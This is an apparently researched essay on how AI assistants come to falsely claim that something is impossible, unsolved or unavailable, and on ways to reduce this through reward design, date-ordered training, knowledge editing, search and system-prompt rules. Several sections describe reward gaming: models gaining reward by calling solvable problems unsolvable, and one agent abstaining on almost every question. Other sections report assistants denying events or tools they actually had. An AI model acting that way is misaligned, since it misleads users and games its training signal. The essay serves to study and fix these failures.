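The closest existing test for claims that something can't be done is probably *Matter-of-Fact* (2025), in which models judge whether claims from materials-science papers with known publication dates are feasible. The models did about equally well on claims from before and after their stated cutoffs. But the task is to predict whether a result is achievable, so a model could do well by reasoning about materials and still tell users that nobody has achieved something when somebody has.

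A direct test of outdated negative claims could start from FreshQA's dated versions. Kirichenko and colleagues have shown how to find answers that changed between two versions. The test would keep only questions whose answer changed from "no" or "never" to "yes", pair each with a similar question whose answer is still "no", and count the current answer as correct. Seven weeks of changes to 600 questions would probably yield very few such cases, so the test's makers would need to compare versions over several years or add other sources, such as records of when browsers began to support `:has()`.

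## How can training reduce false claims of impossibility?

Developers often train models by reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's replies to many problems and the weights change so that high-scoring replies become more likely. This can teach a weak model to call solvable problems unsolvable. Suppose 80 of 100 problems have solutions, and the model can solve 8 of them. A right answer earns 1 point, correctly calling a problem unsolvable also earns 1, and every mistake earns 0. Attempting all 100 problems then earns 8 points, while calling them all unsolvable earns 20, even though 80 of those verdicts are false.

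*Learning the Boundary of Solvability*, by Peng, Chen and colleagues, describes a training method called UnsolvableRL. A central part of the method is a penalty for falsely calling a problem unsolvable. If each false verdict loses half a point, a model that calls everything unsolvable loses 20 points.

### When it pays to say "unsolvable"

Let p be the probability, as far as the model can tell, that a problem is unsolvable. Let ε be its chance of solving a problem that does have a solution, and let ρ be the reward for a false "unsolvable", which is zero or negative. The expected rewards are:

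- for attempting a solution: (1 − p)ε
- for answering "unsolvable": p + (1 − p)ρ

Answering "unsolvable" has the higher expected reward whenever p is greater than (ε − ρ)/(1 + ε − ρ). With ε = 0.1 and no penalty (ρ = 0), this threshold is 0.1/1.1, or about 9%, so the model gains by calling a problem unsolvable even if it estimates a 90% chance that a solution exists. With ρ = −0.5, the threshold rises to 0.6/1.6, or 37.5%.

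That is a big improvement, but it still rewards a model for saying "unsolvable" about some problems that probably have solutions. By the same formula, raising the threshold to 50% would take a penalty of 0.9 points, and raising it to 90% would take 8.9 points. The threshold is higher for a better solver. At ε = 0.7, it is already 41% with no penalty, because an attempt is likely to succeed if the problem has a solution.

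UnsolvableRL also allows a third reply, "beyond my capabilities", which the calculation leaves out. A model that has failed to find a solution can give this reply without claiming that none exists.

### Problems with known answers

To score the replies, Peng and colleagues needed to know which problems were solvable. Their collection, UnsolvableQA, has 637 training problems and 899 test problems, and a little under half of them are unsolvable. Most are puzzles that a conventional program can check for a solution. In the game of 24, for example, the player combines a few numbers by arithmetic to make 24, and a program can try every possible expression.

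To make an unsolvable maze, a program takes a solvable one, blocks a square on a route to the exit, and searches the maze to confirm that no route is left. The solvable and unsolvable mazes look almost the same, so a model can't tell them apart by style. In the other puzzles, the task is to find a route that visits every point of a network exactly once, or to shade a grid of numbers under certain rules.

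No simple program can do this for competition mathematics, so a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek inserted contradictions into problems it had solved. One original problem asks for the largest four-digit number for which changing any one digit to 1 gives a multiple of 7. The answer is 5694. The altered version adds a condition about remainders that 5694 doesn't meet, so a model has to solve the original problem before it can find the contradiction.

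A language model then checked whether each altered problem was unsolvable. If it missed the contradiction, it received the plan for the alteration and checked the problem again. The researchers checked the test set by hand, but the labels on the mathematics problems used for training seem to depend on the model's judgment.

During training, the model writes 12 replies to each problem, and those that score above the group's average become more likely. The rewards are:

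| Reply | If the problem is solvable | If it is unsolvable |
|---|---|---|
| A solution | 1 if right, 0 if wrong | 0 |
| "Unsolvable" | −0.5 | 1 |
| "Beyond my capabilities" | λ(τ − β) | λ(τ − β) |

In the last row, β is the share of the 12 replies that are right, τ is a target for that share, and λ sets the size of the reward. With a target of 0.4, a model that admits it can't answer gains 0.15λ if 3 of the 12 replies are right and loses 0.35λ if 9 are. The target rises during training because a model that improved past a fixed target would lose points for nearly every admission. A version with a fixed target still did about as well overall.

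### What the penalty changed

Peng and colleagues trained two small Qwen models, with about 4 billion and 1.7 billion weights. For the larger one, the share of unsolvable problems recognised rose from 38.8% to 87.5%, and the share of solvable problems solved rose from 43.4% to 69.4%. To find out which parts of the method mattered, they also trained versions without the unsolvable problems, the penalty or both. This table gives the share of solvable problems solved, then the share of unsolvable ones recognised:

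| Training | 4B model | 1.7B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.4% / 38.8% | 23.0% / 41.7% |
| Solvable problems only, no penalty | 57.7% / 62.6% | 22.2% / 68.8% |
| Solvable problems only, with penalty | 65.2% / 44.4% | 26.5% / 4.2% |
| Both kinds, no penalty | 60.6% / 84.8% | 21.6% / 85.0% |
| Both kinds, with penalty | 62.6% / 81.5% | 24.2% / 74.2% |
| Both kinds, with penalty, longer training | 69.4% / 87.5% | 25.5% / 76.4% |

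Without unsolvable examples in training, the penalty reduced the 1.7B model's detection of unsolvable problems from 68.8% to 4.2%. This makes sense, because answering "unsolvable" could never earn a point when every training problem had a solution. The model would probably rarely call a solvable problem unsolvable, but it would also try to solve nearly every impossible one.

When the training included both solvable and unsolvable problems, the penalty lowered the 4B model's detection of unsolvable problems from 84.8% to 81.5% and raised its accuracy on solvable ones from 60.6% to 62.6%. On these figures, the penalty improves overall accuracy if fewer than about 38% of problems are unsolvable, as is probably the case in most real use. But the main experiments used only one training run for each version, so a difference of two points could be due to chance.

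Larger penalties had little further benefit. In short runs with the 4B model, raising the penalty from 0.5 to 2 points lowered detection from 75.8% to 69.4%, while accuracy on solvable problems rose only from 47.0% to 47.9%.

More than half of the 4B model's improvement on solvable problems may have come from practice, since training without unsolvable examples or a penalty already raised its accuracy to 57.7%.

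More seriously, the paper doesn't report how often the trained models called solvable problems unsolvable. The 4B model still failed on 30.6% of the solvable problems, but that figure combines wrong solutions, admissions that it couldn't find a solution, and false claims that none existed. After training, the 1.7B model recognised 95% of the blocked easy mazes but solved none of the open ones. It may have learned to call almost every easy maze unsolvable, and the published scores can't rule that out.

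The skill also transferred unevenly. On a sliding-tile puzzle that was not in the training set, the 4B model's detection of unsolvable cases rose only from 0% to 15.8%. On a set of logic puzzles it rose from 69% to 87%, but the model solved just 8.8% of the solvable ones. On competition mathematics, detection rose from 14.8% to 40.4%. Much stronger models also have difficulty detecting unsolvable mathematics problems. Google's Gemini 3 recognised only 21% of them, although it solved 95% of the solvable ones.

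Some models may already have much of the information they need to recognise an unanswerable problem. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, trained probes on the hidden states of five reasoning models. By the end of the reasoning, most of the probes correctly classified mathematics problems as answerable or unanswerable more than 80% of the time. The researchers then used the probes to decide when, during the reasoning, to encourage the model to abstain. For Qwen3-14B, this raised abstention on unanswerable problems from 54% to 78%, while accuracy on answerable problems fell from 66.6% to 65.0%.

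### Rewarding "I don't know"

Another approach rewards abstention regardless of whether the problem has a solution. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave a model 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer. A guess therefore has a higher expected score than "I don't know" only if it is more than 50% likely to be right, as in confidence-threshold scoring with a threshold of 0.5.

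Researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on factual questions with documents to consult. On the main benchmark, wrong answers fell from 43.5% to 19.4%, right answers rose from 48.8% to 56.6%, and abstentions rose from about 8% to 24%. When the only rewards were 1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, including abstention, right answers reached 60.3%, but 39.5% were still wrong and the model almost never abstained.

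Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for "I don't know":

| Reward for abstaining | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Raising the reward from 0 to 0.5 eliminated 3.6 wrong answers per 100 questions, but also 6.1 right ones. Without documents, Llama's wrong answers fell from 53.1% to 20.5%, averaged over four benchmarks, while its right answers fell only from 32.1% to 31.0%.

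TruthRL discourages a false "no" just as it does any other wrong answer. But it doesn't give the model a separate reply for problems that can't be solved, so it doesn't teach the model to distinguish "this is impossible" from "I can't do this".

Peng and colleagues report that their method, UnsolvableRL, beats TruthRL on the 1.7B model, averaging 45.5% across solvable and unsolvable problems against TruthRL's 39.0%. Their detailed results show that the 45.5% comes from a version trained without unsolvable problems or the penalty. On the 4B model, that version scored 60.2%, almost the same as TruthRL's 59.6%. The version trained with both scored 72.0%, mostly because it recognised more unsolvable problems. The comparison therefore supports training on unsolvable problems, but it isn't good evidence that UnsolvableRL's other rewards are better than TruthRL's.

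### When the right answer changes

The label on a blocked maze stays correct because the maze doesn't change, but labels for claims that something hasn't been done yet can become outdated, in training data as in tests. Levent Alpöge released a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, so training a model to say that nobody has proved it would now reward a false denial. The penalty in UnsolvableRL can therefore make a model more careful about saying "no", but the model needs current information to identify which denials are outdated.

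Putting dates in a model's training text can help it handle change. *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases* (2021) showed that a model trained this way was easier to update. In one-thirtieth of the training steps, it performed about as well as a model retrained from scratch, without getting worse on older facts. Ordinary training on new text alone tends to overwrite old facts, because the model can't distinguish facts that are out of date from those that were true at another time.

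The order of the training text also matters. Developers usually shuffle it, so a model may be trained on a page from 2024 before one from 2020. In *Understanding Data Temporality Impact on Large Language Models Pre-training*, Fabre, Pilchen and colleagues (2026) instead trained a model with 6 billion weights on web pages in the order a crawler collected them from 2018 to 2025. They compared it with a similar model trained on shuffled pages from 2020 to 2024.

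The model trained in date order scored lower than the shuffled model on general tests for much of its training but caught up by the end. It also gave more current answers to questions about changing facts, such as who coaches the Charlotte Hornets, while the shuffled model did best on older facts. The two models read pages from different ranges of years, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of order. The results still fit van Adrichem and colleagues' finding that a later training stage with newer text can change which year a model treats as the present.

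Zhao and Zhu (2026), in *Specialists Learn Faster*, controlled the order of the training data more strictly by using invented biographies. Each of 25,000 imaginary people appeared 1,000 times between 2000 and 2024, and their employers and cities sometimes changed. Models trained on each person's records in date order later needed 27% to 58% fewer training steps to learn a new fact than models trained on the same records in shuffled order.

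However, models trained in date order did poorly on questions about earlier years. When records are in date order, neighbouring ones usually name the same employer, so a model can predict the employer without using the year. In shuffled text, records naming different employers appear close together, so the model has to use the year to choose between them. Zhao and Zhu got good results on both past and present facts by shuffling the older records and putting only the recent ones in date order.

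They then briefly trained Google's existing Gemma 2 9B model further on data arranged in this way. Its accuracy on current facts rose from 42% to 98%. Much of that rise could come from training on the new records, whatever their order. The effect of the order is clearer in later updates, which a version trained on shuffled data needed 1.8 times as many steps to learn. None of these experiments tested negative claims, but a model that learns faster that someone has changed employer might also learn faster that something now exists.

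### Adding new facts to an existing model

Retraining a large model from scratch is expensive, but developers can instead continue training it on newer text. In *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026) did this with six open models, using educational web pages collected after each model's cutoff. They tested the models on questions drawn from daily news.

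Five of the six models improved on events after their original cutoff. The average gain was 0.043 on a 0-to-1 scale. Average performance on 13 general tests changed by at most 0.01 for each model. A carefully filtered collection worked as well as one more than six times its size.

These averages include many changes in both directions. On true-or-false questions about events after the cutoff, OLMo 2 7B corrected 25.3% of its answers but got another 13.1% wrong that it had previously got right. Some of these changes could be due to guessing. When the researchers later trained two of the updated models to prefer better-rated replies, one lost some of its gains while the other improved further.

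Between 60% and 70% of the web addresses in the newer collections had already appeared in an earlier one. Öncel and colleagues think this repetition helped the models remember old facts. It could also preserve old denials. A fresh crawl will still include posts from 2010 saying that CSS has no parent selector, and continued training would expose the model to them again.

To correct one such claim, a developer could train the model on text written for that purpose. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) found that models trained on varied statements of a new fact were better at using it to answer unfamiliar questions than models trained on one statement repeatedly. If a model claims that CSS has no parent selector, training it on several explanations and uses of `:has()` would therefore probably work better than repeating "CSS has a parent selector".

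*Knowledge editing* is a more targeted method that makes a small change to a model's weights so that the model gives a new answer about one fact. Developers can check that the edit works and that unrelated answers stay the same, but problems can build up over many edits. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) found that every method tested in a long series of edits eventually got worse, although some lasted longer than others.

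*EngramEdit* (2026) reports one of the better results. Its method changes only the stored entries for selected short word sequences and limits changes to entries that the model uses often. After 5,000 edits, the model kept more than 96% of its average score on six general tasks, though its score on one of them fell further.

Editing a model's knowledge can make it worse at telling good evidence from bad, a side effect that matters for false denials and that general tests can miss. Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, made 1,000 edits to a Qwen model with 7 billion weights. With the gentlest editing method, the model's score on a broad multiple-choice exam stayed at 62.75%. Anand also asked the model about facts that none of the edits had touched, giving it a correct, an outdated and a misleading document for each. Its accuracy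 on these questions fell from 59.2% before editing to 47.1% after.

Anand's test was deliberately harder than many real searches, which don't always return such conflicting documents. Even so, editing might correct a model's claim about `:has()` while making it more likely to reject a good page about another new feature. Anand also found that after 1,000 edits, three of five combinations of model and editing method scored no better than guessing on the exam, although the edits themselves still appeared to work.

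### Rewards for searching before giving up

An assistant that can search doesn't need every new fact in its weights, but it needs to search for long enough. Ordinary rewards for right answers can discourage this. *EchoSpec* (2026) examined training in which wrong answers and abstentions both earned nothing. The researchers had removed the necessary evidence for some test questions, so the right reply was to abstain. A Qwen model abstained on 47% of these questions before training, but on only 3% to 14% within 100 training steps.

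The same work tested what happens when many pages repeat a false claim. Search agents found the original evidence in 53% to 72% of attempts when one page repeated the claim, but in only 20% to 31% when eight pages did, because the claim filled the top results and the agents stopped searching. An outdated statement that something does not exist or cannot be done could have the same effect if many websites copied it. When agents found the original evidence, they followed the false claim much less often, which suggests that training should reward them for searching further.

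Simply rewarding an agent for abstaining can make false claims of impossibility more common. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, trained a search agent with 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and 0.05 for abstaining. When the agent had no earlier training in how to search, it learned to abstain on 99.9% of questions and answered none correctly. Abstaining earned 0.05 points immediately, while a right answer required several successful searches. A weak solver has the same incentive to call a solvable problem unsolvable.

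Zhang and colleagues got better results by making the reward for abstaining depend on the question. They first measured p, the share of attempts in which an ordinary search agent answered the question correctly. The basic reward was 1 − p^γ, where γ is a setting between 0 and 1 that they call the "courage" factor. They reduced this reward if the agent began to abstain more often than expected.

Suppose the agent answers a question correctly in 30% of attempts, so trying earns 0.3 points on average. With γ = 1, abstaining earns 0.7, and the agent does better by giving up. With γ = 0.2, abstaining earns about 0.21, so the agent does better by searching for an answer.

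With γ = 0.2, an agent that had already learned to search abstained on 19.2% of questions, compared with 1.2% for one trained without a reward for abstaining. When it did answer, it was right 66.2% of the time, up from 55.9%. Because it answered fewer questions, the share of all questions it got right fell from 55.2% to 52.9%. Zhang and colleagues warn that such an agent may abstain more often on topics that its training data cover poorly, such as minority cultures.

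This method encourages an agent to keep searching when it has a reasonable chance of success, but otherwise rewards it for answering "not enough information" rather than a justified "no". A reward aimed at false denials could use pairs of search questions. In one question, the thing would exist but take several searches to find, and a "no" would lose points. In the other, a complete register would show that the thing didn't exist, and a "no" would earn a point only if the agent had found the register first. The developer would need to recheck the labels before each training run. No published experiment appears to have tested such a reward.

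## What can search, dates and instructions do for a deployed assistant?

Developers can also reduce false denials without retraining the model, by giving the assistant today's date, a search tool and written rules for using both. Most of this goes into the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions, which the developer can change at any time.

A system prompt can be long. *Claude's System Prompt* (2025) counts 16,739 words in Claude's, compared with 2,218 in the one for OpenAI's o4-mini in ChatGPT. The largest part of Claude's prompt describes its tools and how to use them.

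The software developer Simon Willison notes in *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt* (2025) that nearly every provider puts the current date at the start of the system prompt. Suppose a model's training data end in January 2026 and a user asks in December who runs a company. If the model has the date, it can work out that about ten months have passed and search or warn the user that the answer may be old, which it would otherwise have little reason to do. Van Adrichem and colleagues found that a model may still write as if it were an earlier year even when it has the date.

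Whether the model gets a date also depends on how people reach it. Anthropic's published prompts apply only to its web and mobile apps, not to the API, which other companies use to build Claude into their products. By contrast, when Willison (2025) asked GPT-5 for the date through OpenAI's API, it answered correctly even though he hadn't supplied the date. Adding a custom system prompt didn't remove the hidden date. Some developers objected to this in the forum thread *OpenAI injecting a date into the prompt breaks evaluations*. For example, a test that asks a model to answer as of an earlier date could then contain two conflicting dates.

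### What Anthropic tells Claude about recent events

The Claude 4 prompt from May 2025 gave January 2025 as the model's reliable cutoff. It told Claude to answer as a well-informed person from that month would when talking to someone from today. Under the prompt, Claude "neither agrees with nor denies" users' claims about later events and explains that it can't know either way. A model that followed this rule would not have told users that the capture of Maduro "didn't happen".

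Anthropic's comparison table listed the end of Claude 4's training data as March 2025, two months later than the date in the prompt. Willison guesses that the earlier date keeps Claude from answering confidently about months on which it has only partial information. That would fit the results of *LLMLagBench*, in which some models had information about only a fraction of the events from shortly before their final cutoff.

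Despite the general rule, Claude would deny that Donald Trump was president unless the prompt included that fact, according to Willison (2026) in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*. The model had learned that Trump's claims to have won the 2020 election were false, and this apparently outweighed what it had learned about the 2024 election. Anthropic removed that fact from the prompt in April 2026 with Opus 4.7, whose reliable knowledge cutoff is January 2026. A developer can correct any single denial this way, but only after someone notices it.

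The rules about search changed more. Anthropic doesn't publish the descriptions of Claude's tools, but people have extracted and leaked them. In the leaked text from May 2025, Claude was to answer from memory on stable topics and search on fast-changing ones. When it was unclear whether a question needed a search, Claude was to answer directly and offer to search.

A leaked copy of the Opus 4.7 prompt, *Claude Opus 4.7 — System Prompt Diff*, reverses that last rule. A new section called "search_first" requires a search before every factual answer about the present-day world, including who holds a role, what something costs, whether a law still applies and what is newest in a category. It adds that "Claude's confidence on topics is not an excuse to skip search".

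Elbadry and colleagues found that a model's confidence is a poor guide to whether its answer is outdated, which supports that last instruction. But the rule may fail when a question is less obviously about the present than "Who is the prime minister?" For example, a model may treat "Can CSS select a parent element?" as a timeless question about how CSS works and not search.

An instruction to search also doesn't cover what to do when the search finds nothing. In its published prompts from late 2025, such as the one for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic told Claude not to draw overconfident conclusions from search results or from a lack of them.

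### What Claude must check before it says "I don't have access"

Opus 4.7 has more tools than are listed at the start of a conversation. Some are *deferred*, which means the model has to find and load them with another tool, tool_search. If it assumed the initial list was complete, it could wrongly tell a user that it had no access to a calendar or past conversations.

Anthropic's published prompt requires Claude to call tool_search before concluding that it can't reach someone's location, memory, calendar, files, past conversations or any other external data. Under the wording Willison quotes, a claim to lack access is "only correct after tool_search confirms no matching tool exists".

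The leaked copy instructs Claude to search for tools twice when answering "did my team win last night", first to find out which team the user supports and then to get the score. Claude should treat these searches as having almost no downside. It should also ignore any statement elsewhere in its context that it can't see earlier conversations, because two of its tools let it see them.

A strict rule suits tool search because the developer controls a finite catalogue of tools. But tool_search can miss a tool if Claude describes it in the wrong words, and an empty result justifies only a claim about access. If Claude finds no calendar tool, it can tell the user that it can't read the calendar, but not that the user has no meeting on Friday.

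OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that describes how its models should behave. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) tells the assistant to be explicit if it can't carry out an instruction, and then to follow the remaining ones. That passage doesn't require the assistant to check first that it really can't carry out the instruction. An update on 18 August 2026 clarified how to handle false or unsupported premises and added a section headed "Be clear about capabilities and limits", according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*.

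Google's rules are harder to compare. When Opus 4.7 came out, Anthropic was the only major AI lab that published its consumer chatbot's system prompts, according to Willison.

### Do the instructions work?

A written rule shows what a developer wants, but the model may not follow it. OpenAI states in the October 2025 Model Spec that its production models "do not yet fully reflect" the document. Willison reads system prompts as lists of things the models used to do wrong. On that reading, the tool_search rule suggests that Claude had been denying abilities it had, but the rule's existence doesn't show that the denials stopped.

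In one small trial, Willison gave Claude Sonnet 4 an instruction from Claude 3.7's prompt to quote every condition of a classic puzzle before answering, which was meant to catch any alterations. He tested it with an altered riddle in which the surgeon is explicitly the boy's father. The model still got it wrong and needed repeated prodding. In a broader study, *When Absence Is Evidence*, most added instructions reduced one kind of error but increased another.

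Anthropic could test whether the tool_search rule works by running the same requests with and without it. Half of the requests should need a tool that Claude has but can't see, to reveal false denials. The other half should need a tool that Claude doesn't have, to reveal whether the rule also leads Claude to invent an ability or waste time searching.

### Why an assistant that can search sometimes doesn't

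Assistants don't search before every answer. After ChatGPT and Perplexity denied that Maduro had been captured, Wired called the errors "expected behavior" for models with an old training cutoff. Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism disagrees in CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026). When it put Wired's question to ChatGPT two days later, ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model that quickly, so the Tow Center blames inconsistent decisions about when to search.

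Searching costs money and makes the user wait, so companies use automatic routing, which decides from the wording and context of a question whether to search. They don't disclose how the routing works, and it probably changes often. The system can wrongly judge that the training data are enough for a question that needs fresh information. A Perplexity spokesperson told Wired that its system had flagged a question as "likely fraud", which the Tow Center takes to mean that the system used less computing power on the answer.

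The Tow Center's explanation is convincing, but repeating one question isn't enough to establish it. OpenAI may have changed the routing in those two days, or the surge in news coverage may have made it more obvious that the question needed a search.

Wired used free versions, and the Tow Center doesn't compare them with paid ones. Free users often get different models. For example, when OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT in July 2026, it left out free and logged-out users. A cheaper model may have an older cutoff or make worse decisions about searching, but that doesn't show that free versions search less.

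CJR also argues that it is "a product defect" when an advertised search feature fails to start on a plain question about current events, and that users shouldn't have to guess when it will fail. That seems right, because users can't see how their question was routed, and a flat denial gives no sign that the assistant didn't search.

### Seven chatbots on how to vote

Voting rules change often, and a mistake about them can cause someone to lose their vote. Many people now ask chatbots about these rules. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that more than 5% of US conversations in its Claude app on Election Day were about elections or voting.

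The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good tested ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two Google search features on questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions. Gardner (2026) reports in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that 13.9% of answers about voting logistics in the October sample were outdated or wrong on a stated fact, and 5.9% could mislead a voter, for instance into missing a deadline.

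A third of Claude's voting answers were wrong or outdated, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (NPR, 2026) reports Anthropic's reply that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. This is plausible, since the Claude app's system prompt doesn't apply to the developer interface. But the nonprofit told NPR that it got comparable results on the web interface. If so, the missing safeguards can't explain most of Claude's errors.

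A lack of searching can't explain all the mistakes either. The full study covered 151,872 answers with 1,571,181 citations, about ten per answer. The assistants evidently consulted the web a great deal and still made mistakes, though some answers may have had no sources.

The test wasn't designed to measure false denials. It counts an answer that wrongly says a state doesn't allow registration on Election Day the same as one that wrongly says it does. The results do show that Spanish speakers would more often be left without an answer. For the same voting questions, 32% of attempts in Spanish ended in a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% in English.

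Other tests also found frequent errors. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) describes a study that found nearly a third of chatbots' voting answers incomplete or outdated. The Washington Post asked six chatbots for voter guides covering every US county. *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) reports that the chatbots often made mistakes because they cited websites with wrong information that seemed to be partly AI-written. ChatGPT, for instance, listed a Missouri Senate race that wasn't on the ballot.

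### When search finds a false page

*DRNOISE* (2026) measures how much harm one such page can do. Each of its 100 tasks has an answer that no single record contains but that an agent can work out by combining several. In one task, the agent must find which supplier had a valid safety certificate on 31 March 2024 and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. The vendor directory and delivery records together show that it was Brindle Components.

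The researchers then added one ordinary-looking document that directly stated a wrong answer. For the supplier task, it was a trade review naming Orison Fabrication. All the correct records stayed available.

| Model | Right without the false page | Right with it | Right answers replaced by the false one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96% | 26% | 73% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82% | 16% | 80% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82% | 1% | 96% |
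| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 89% | 1% | 98% |

GPT-5.4 found at least one of the correct records in every task, but its average number of searches fell from 7.1 to 4.5. When the researchers gave it all the records along with the false page, it got 91 of 100 right, so it could usually resolve the conflict when it had all the evidence.

Instructions helped, and specific ones helped much more than a general one. In one set of runs, GPT-5.4 got 12 tasks right with the false page present. A general instruction to verify evidence raised this to 28. Two specific instructions, which told the model to treat summaries differently from underlying records, raised it to 67 and 64. The researchers wrote those two knowing what kind of false page the model would see, so a developer who doesn't know this would probably gain less.

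The false claim had less influence when it appeared in a hedged, anonymous forum post, but GPT-5.4 still adopted it in 54% of the tasks it had otherwise solved. The claim had about the same influence in an official audit report as in the trade review.

These tasks are harder than most searches because the false answer is easy to find and the true one takes work to find. When the researchers replaced one chain of records with a report that stated the true answer, GPT-5.4's score with the false page present rose from 12 to 63. But old negative claims can create a similar imbalance. The 2010 post stating that "there are no parent selectors in CSS" gives a direct answer, while the evidence against it is scattered across browser release notes.

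OpenAI's Model Spec tells the assistant to ignore instructions that appear in web pages unless someone with authority has approved them. This protects against prompt injection, but it doesn't apply to the false pages in *DRNOISE*, which contain untrue claims and no instructions.

So should an assistant trust search results over its memory? Let p be the chance that its remembered answer is outdated, r the chance that a search corrects an outdated answer, and f the chance that a search replaces a correct answer with a false one. If all errors are equally harmful and the price of searching is negligible, deferring to search reduces errors when:

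pr > (1 − p)f

Suppose a "not yet" claim was true at a cutoff 18 months ago, and deferring to search would correct it 80% of the time if it has since become false (r = 0.8). If the yearly hazard is 0.1, the chance that the claim is now false (p) is about 14%. Deferring to search then does more harm than good if the rate at which it overturns claims that are still true (f) exceeds about 13%. If the hazard is 0.5, p is about 53% and the threshold for f rises to about 89%. A rule to trust search therefore makes most sense for facts that change quickly. For slower ones, the assistant should look for the underlying record before it changes its answer, and tell the user if its sources disagree.

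### Rewriting a flat denial

Erdős Problem 1043, about the shadows of regions defined by polynomials, shows how much the wording of a negative answer matters. If a user had asked on 1 October 2025 whether anyone had solved it, a flat "No, this problem is still open" would have been false, because Pommerenke had settled it in 1961, drawing on an earlier paper in German.

An assistant that had made a modest search could have replied:

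> I found no published solution as of 1 October 2025. The Erdős Problems website lists this problem as open, and a search of English-language papers for its wording found nothing. I haven't checked papers in other languages or results stated in different terms, so I may have missed a solution.

Every sentence of this answer would have been true, even though a solution existed. The date lets someone who reads the answer later judge how old it is. The description of the search keeps it from sounding like a proof, and the gaps tell the user where to look next. (The example benefits from hindsight, since an assistant wouldn't know in advance which gap mattered.)

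The new wording doesn't replace a better search. If the assistant had found the 1961 paper, it could have reported that the problem had been solved.

Users may not welcome long caveats. In March 2026, OpenAI changed GPT-5.3 Instant to reduce "unnecessary dead ends, caveats, and overly declarative phrasing", citing user feedback. The prompt for Claude Opus 4.7 includes an instruction to keep disclaimers brief. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* found that students were less likely to return after refusals and messages about limits.

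But expressing doubt can help people reach the right answer. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered medical questions, some with access to answers from a fictional AI search engine. When those answers included first-person doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but", people trusted the system less and agreed with it less often, but got more questions right, apparently because fewer of them accepted its wrong answers. Impersonal wording, such as "It's not clear, but", had weaker effects that weren't statistically significant.

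The experiment didn't test answers that give a date and describe a search, but these findings support using a short first-person caveat rather than a long list of warnings. The answer about Problem 1043 could be shortened to one sentence: "I found no published solution as of 1 October 2025, but I searched only English-language papers for the problem's own wording."
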